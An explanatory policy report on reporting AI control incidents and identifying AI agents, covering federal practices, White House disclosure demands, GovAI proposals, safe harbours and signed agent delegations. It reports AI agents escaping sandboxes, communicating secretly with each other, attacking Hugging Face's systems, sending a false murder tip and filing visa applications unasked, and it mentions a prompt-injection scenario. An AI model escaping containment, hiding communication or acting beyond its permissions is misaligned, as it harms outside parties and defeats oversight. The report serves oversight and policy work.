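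This distinction matters because the remedies differ. If hidden text on a web page told an agent to copy private files, the company needs to stop its agents from obeying such text and perhaps find whoever wrote it. If the agent copied the files without such an instruction, there is no attacker to find, and the cause may be in its training. Counting both as the same kind of event would also make it harder to learn how often models exceed their limits unprompted.

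The definitions would probably apply to these invented cases as follows:

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| An agent gets out of its sandbox and onto the internet, but touches nobody else's system | Control incident |
| An engineer finds an open internet connection in a sandbox before any agent uses it | Control near miss |
| Hidden text on a web page directs an agent to email out a private file | Cybersecurity incident only |
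| An agent spends company money on computing time that nobody asked for | Control incident, though no computer was attacked |

Investigators may not know at first whether someone directed an agent. In July, Hugging Face could not tell who was behind the agents in its systems. Some cases also fall between directed and undirected, such as the agent that paused during that attack and continued when another agent posted "GO". It had received a kind of instruction, but not from its operator or, as far as anyone knows, from an attacker. This case would probably still meet the definition, which covers several agents acting together.

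The agencies' descriptions are slightly inconsistent. NSA (2026) summarises control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only this summary might not report an escape that affected nobody else.

The clinic's booking assistant is probably outside the main scope of the practices, which are intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices may also apply to operators of such agents.

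### Practices for sending and receiving alerts

The agencies advise companies to decide in advance what counts as a control incident or near miss and how to score its severity. Relevant factors include what the agents did and how much they affected internal or external systems. The agencies leave a common scale to future work, so for now two companies could score the same event very differently. A company's own scale would still help its staff. If OpenAI had already listed secret communication between agents as serious, the staff on call on 27 June would not have had to judge its importance during a busy shift.

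The recommended practices also include planning the response to each kind of event, building a way to stop agents quickly, and running drills. Johnson says senior executives should be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should hear about the risks before they decide.

Companies should also create channels through which outsiders can report control incidents. Of the federal practices, this would most help people outside the industry, but it works only if they know which company to contact. The Philadelphia police had no way of knowing which company to contact when they received the false murder tip. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the July tip only in late September and that the police heard in early October. The police criticised the delay.

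After an incident, a company should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. Hoefer adds that it should keep tamper-resistant logs, write an after-action report and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. These steps would have been relevant before OpenAI restarted its tests in July.

The last three practices deal separately with affected parties, the government and the public, which makes sense because they need different information at different times. A company whose passwords an agent has stolen needs to know at once which ones to replace. The public can wait until the company has replaced them, and publishing too early might help a thief.

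The agencies also want reports of near misses, and there could be many. Johnson reports that researchers at AI companies have said hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. Someone in government would have to read and compare the reports.

### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

A week before the agencies published their voluntary practices, the White House announced that reporting was compulsory. On 9 October Anthropic told the administration's new Super Intelligence Force about several past incidents, including 20 visa applications that a model had submitted to the State Department. The task force replied that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this process "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

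The statement does not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. It cites no statute, only a memorandum of understanding with leading AI companies, although Curi and colleagues report that the requirements apply to all AI companies. It also does not define an incident or say when "immediately" begins. Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September and reported them within about two weeks. The delay was about five months if counted from the first visa application, in May. Companies would have no reason to look harder for incidents if the delay were measured from discovery, but could be punished for finding old ones if it were measured from the event.

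At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to do its work, which would take it into February 2027. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building the system for reporting.

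The task force is interested in more kinds of event than the agencies' definition covers, including jailbreaks and hacks. A company may therefore have to report an attack on its model to the task force even if the attack is not a control incident. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Those organisations would often be the victims, and in July a victim was the first to notice.

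### The states and GovAI's proposals

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI notified the EU's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require a developer to share its lessons with the rest of the industry.

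New York's RAISE Act created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law, which covers only frontier models and critical harms.

GovAI makes seven recommendations to state and EU policymakers. Its general argument is that the public learned of recent incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The events of 2026 provide an example in support of most of the recommendations:

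| Recommendation | Why it might help |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The secret message board that OpenAI's staff found in June was a warning, and no reporting law clearly covered it |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | METR came at OpenAI's invitation, and its remit left out the missed warnings |
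| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it, but not whose they were |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI took about 11 months to disclose its earliest case, and a log kept for six months would have been gone |
| Pilot safe harbours for companies | A frank early report could become evidence against the company that wrote it |
| Require plans for repairs, check that companies carry them out and share the lessons | Agents escaped again within two days of OpenAI restarting its tests |

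Near misses are the hardest of these to put into law. A duty to report them needs a threshold, and "reasonably foreseeable risk" leaves a lot to the company's judgement. A regulator could make the duty more manageable by naming a few events that always count, such as an agent obtaining credentials it was not given.

The federal practices recommend working with outside auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have more experience with intrusions, but METR's main finding in July was about why the agents attacked, and an ordinary intrusion investigator might not have looked for that. A serious case probably needs both kinds of expertise, and an investigator whose access does not depend on the company's goodwill.

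### Safe harbour for companies

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep its reports short.

A safe harbour could reduce this problem, but its effect on victims depends on what it protects. Suppose an agent deletes a small firm's customer records, and the developer reports this within a day and admits that its staff had seen similar behaviour before.

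If the law only waives the regulator's fine, the small firm can still sue and use the report as evidence. If the law also keeps the report out of court, the firm can sue but has to use the developer's logs and messages to prove what the developer knew, which is expensive, especially for a firm that has just lost its customer records. If the law bars the lawsuit, the firm bears the loss, and the developer has less reason to prevent another loss.

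American law already has versions of the first two protections in the FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots and the limits on using hospitals' device reports in lawsuits. These seem better models for AI than immunity from lawsuits, because they encourage reporting while still letting victims sue for compensation.

The administration may be moving in this direction. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the website of Emergent, which sells AI software tools, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If this is correct, the task force has softened its 9 October warning that it would not tolerate late notification. Limiting regulatory liability would not by itself stop a victim from suing.

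A 2015 law also gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, but EconoTimes reported in November that it was close to expiring. Even if Congress renews it, the law may not help with a control incident that involves no attack on a computer, such as a false tip to the police.

Companies might also hesitate to report because the AI task force isn't separate from the agencies that could punish them. One of its co-chairs leads the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, and the task force expects companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement. Pilots, by contrast, can report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. AI reporting would be closer to the aviation model if near misses went to an agency that can't punish anyone and serious incidents went to one that can.

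Regulators and courts have reason not to grant immunity for reporting alone. A company might wait to report until a journalist or victim was about to expose it. It might also report on time but leave out the worst part, as Cruise did. To be protected, a company should have to submit a complete report, tell the victims and keep its logs.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices do include coordination with affected parties and a channel for outsiders' reports, but both are voluntary, and most of the advice is for the company whose agents caused the harm. The practices offer little practical help to a victim that does not know whose agent it was dealing with.

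GovAI recommends a pilot, which seems sensible because there is little evidence that legal protection makes AI companies report more. To judge the pilot, regulators would need to compare the reports they receive with incidents that come to light in other ways. A rise in the number of reports would not be enough to show that protection works, since companies might send more of the harmless ones.

### Open models and everyday agents

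These measures mainly concern the companies that build the most capable models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out much of the risk from AI agents. New York's law defines frontier models partly by the computing power and money used to train them. The harm an agent can do to other people depends at least as much on how independently it works, where it is used and which tools it has. A weaker model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a stronger one that only answers questions.

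Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create another gap. A company that hosts its own model can search its records, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face breach, but it cannot do that for a copy running on someone else's computer. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might know no more about it than the public.

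Everyday agents are already common. According to Matias and Zhang, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, many for finance and business, and Meta's agent system Muse quickly passed four million users after its release in September. The two researchers therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. In the clinic's case, the software firm could then have to file a report even if the assistant ran on a small open model.

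Cost is the main difficulty. A computing threshold is crude, but companies can tell whether they have crossed it, and only a few do. A rule based on autonomy and tools could cover thousands of small firms, many of which would not know they were covered. Matias and Zhang suggest rules on conflicts of interest and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They also note that there are no standards for what an AI incident report or a later analysis should contain. A sensible compromise might give small firms a short form like FLARE-AI's and reserve full investigations for serious harm.

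Wider reporting would also depend more on outsiders, because no frontier developer would be watching these agents. Someone who receives a strange message or booking from an agent would need to know whom to tell.

### How an outsider could learn who runs an agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving identifiers to individual instances of AI systems, such as a particular chat session. People dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information, including whom to contact if it malfunctioned. The paper compares this to aircraft, which are identified individually as well as by model, such as the Boeing 747. If one aircraft has a fault, investigators can find both that aircraft and others of the same model.

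An identifier alone does not prove that anyone authorised the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding a signed delegation. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has given the agent certain powers. The design extends existing systems that let people log in to a website with an account from another company.

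Suppose the clinic's software firm adds an agent that requests scans through a hospital's website. A public register might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Scan agent 17 |
| Acts for | The clinic |
| Developer | The software firm |
| Model | The model company's release of 4 May |
| Report problems to | The software firm's incident desk |
| Status | Active |

The agent also has a pair of keys, which are long numbers. It signs its requests with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key in the register. The clinic has its own pair of keys.

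The clinic's manager first signs a delegation allowing agent 17 to request scans, but not cancel them, until 31 March. When the agent wants a scan, it calculates a signature:

σ = Sign(k, m ‖ t ‖ n)

Here k is the agent's private key, m is the request, t is the time and n is a number that the agent uses only once. As before, ‖ joins the pieces. The agent sends all of these except the key, along with the delegation.

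The hospital's website then checks four things:

1. The agent's signature matches the request and the public key.
2. The clinic signed the delegation.
3. The delegation permits this action and has not expired.
4. Nobody has revoked the delegation or the agent's key.

If someone changed the request on the way, the first check would fail. If someone copied the whole request and sent it again, the website would recognise the number n and refuse the request.

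One afternoon the agent requests 30 scans for the same patient. Every request passes because the clinic authorised the agent to request scans. A hospital clerk notices the duplicates, finds "scan agent 17" beside each booking and looks up the name. She sends the incident desk the agent's name, the times and the booking numbers, and the hospital blocks the agent.

The software firm can now find those requests in its log. It might discover that the agent tries again whenever the hospital's confirmation page loads slowly. The entry also includes the model's name, so if the model is at fault, the firm can tell the model company in its report which release to examine. The clerk could start this process without knowing about the clinic's contracts.

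The clinic can withdraw its delegation to the agent, or the software firm can revoke the agent's key. If the hospital updates its list of revoked keys once an hour, a revoked agent could keep operating for up to an hour on a site that had not blocked it. Revoking agent 17 would not repair agents 18 to 40, which do the same job for other clinics, so the firm still has to fix the fault. Someone at the incident desk also has to read the clerk's message.

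### Hidden, borrowed and stolen identities

An agent that sends no identifier may look like an ordinary visitor, so a website that wanted to refuse such agents would first have to distinguish them from people. A hospital could require every visitor to its website to log in, but a police site that takes anonymous tips would turn away some witnesses if it did the same.

Identifiers would probably have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents had no reason to attach them. The federal practices recommend sending any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway. A gateway could add an identifier without relying on the agent, but the agents in July got around their limits.

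The false murder tip and the visa applications are more promising cases for identifiers, because the models were filling in ordinary web forms, apparently without trying to hide. If the software around the model had attached an identifier to each form, the police or the State Department could have contacted Anthropic months earlier, assuming their websites kept the identifier and somebody looked at it.

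Agents can also share an identity, either because several use one login or because one starts another and lets it use the same key. A complaint would then reach the right company but might identify the wrong agent. Giving each agent its own key helps, and so does requiring a new signed delegation whenever one agent passes work to another. The second agent should never receive wider powers than the first.

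Theft is worse, because the record then points to an innocent party. If someone steals agent 17's key, the thief's signatures are valid and the register names the clinic. A signature proves that someone used the key, but not who, so relying on it alone would repeat the Post Office's mistake with Horizon. A clinic that denies sending a request should be able to ask for other evidence, such as the software firm's logs or the request's network address. Keys that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use them.

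### What an identifier reveals

An identifier that makes it easier to complain about an agent also makes it easier to track the agent's user. If someone's personal agent used the same identifier on every website, those sites could combine their records and learn that the person had looked up a disease, a divorce lawyer and a new job. A delegation that authorised an agent to book cancer scans for a named patient would also reveal a probable illness to anyone who read it.

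The agent could use a different identifier on each website, and only the organisation that issued them would know that they belong to the same person. A website could still check that the identifier was valid and send a complaint through the issuer. The issuer would reveal the person's name only under set conditions, such as a court order. This protects people's privacy from the websites, but leaves the issuer with a list of which websites each person's agent visited, which a thief or a government might want.

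The loss of privacy is smaller when the agent works for a company. The hospital needs to know that the clinic sent agent 17, but the name of the clinic's manager can stay in the clinic's records. Requiring identifiers from businesses first would cover many of the agents that handle money or patients, without making individuals give their names to every site they visit.

### Standards and adoption

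Governments have begun to recommend some of these measures. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain have written joint guidance on agentic AI. TechInformed, apparently describing the same guidance, reports that developers should give each agent its own keys or certificates. It says operators should keep a trusted registry, link each identity to an authorised role and deny access to any unlisted agent. It adds that agents and the services they contact should both prove their identity before exchanging data.

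These controls mainly help an organisation manage the agents that use its own systems. A private registry would let the clinic identify an agent in its calendar, but would not help a stranger who received a message from that agent. The stranger would need either a public register or an identifier that includes a contact address.

Some request-signing technology is already in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, signs its web requests using an existing internet standard, so a website can check that they come from OpenAI's service. The signature does not identify the customer who gave the agent its task, but it may be enough for a complaint about malfunction, since OpenAI can look up the session if it still has the records. The September draft on agent identity that Zhao and colleagues discuss is another step towards common rules.

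NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November announcement of the resulting report, lists as future work updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, sharing information, collecting evidence, and clarifying who is responsible for what among model developers, deployers and users. Until those groups agree on their responsibilities, the hospital clerk's complaint about agent 17 could reach the software firm, the clinic and the model company, and each could assume that another was dealing with it.
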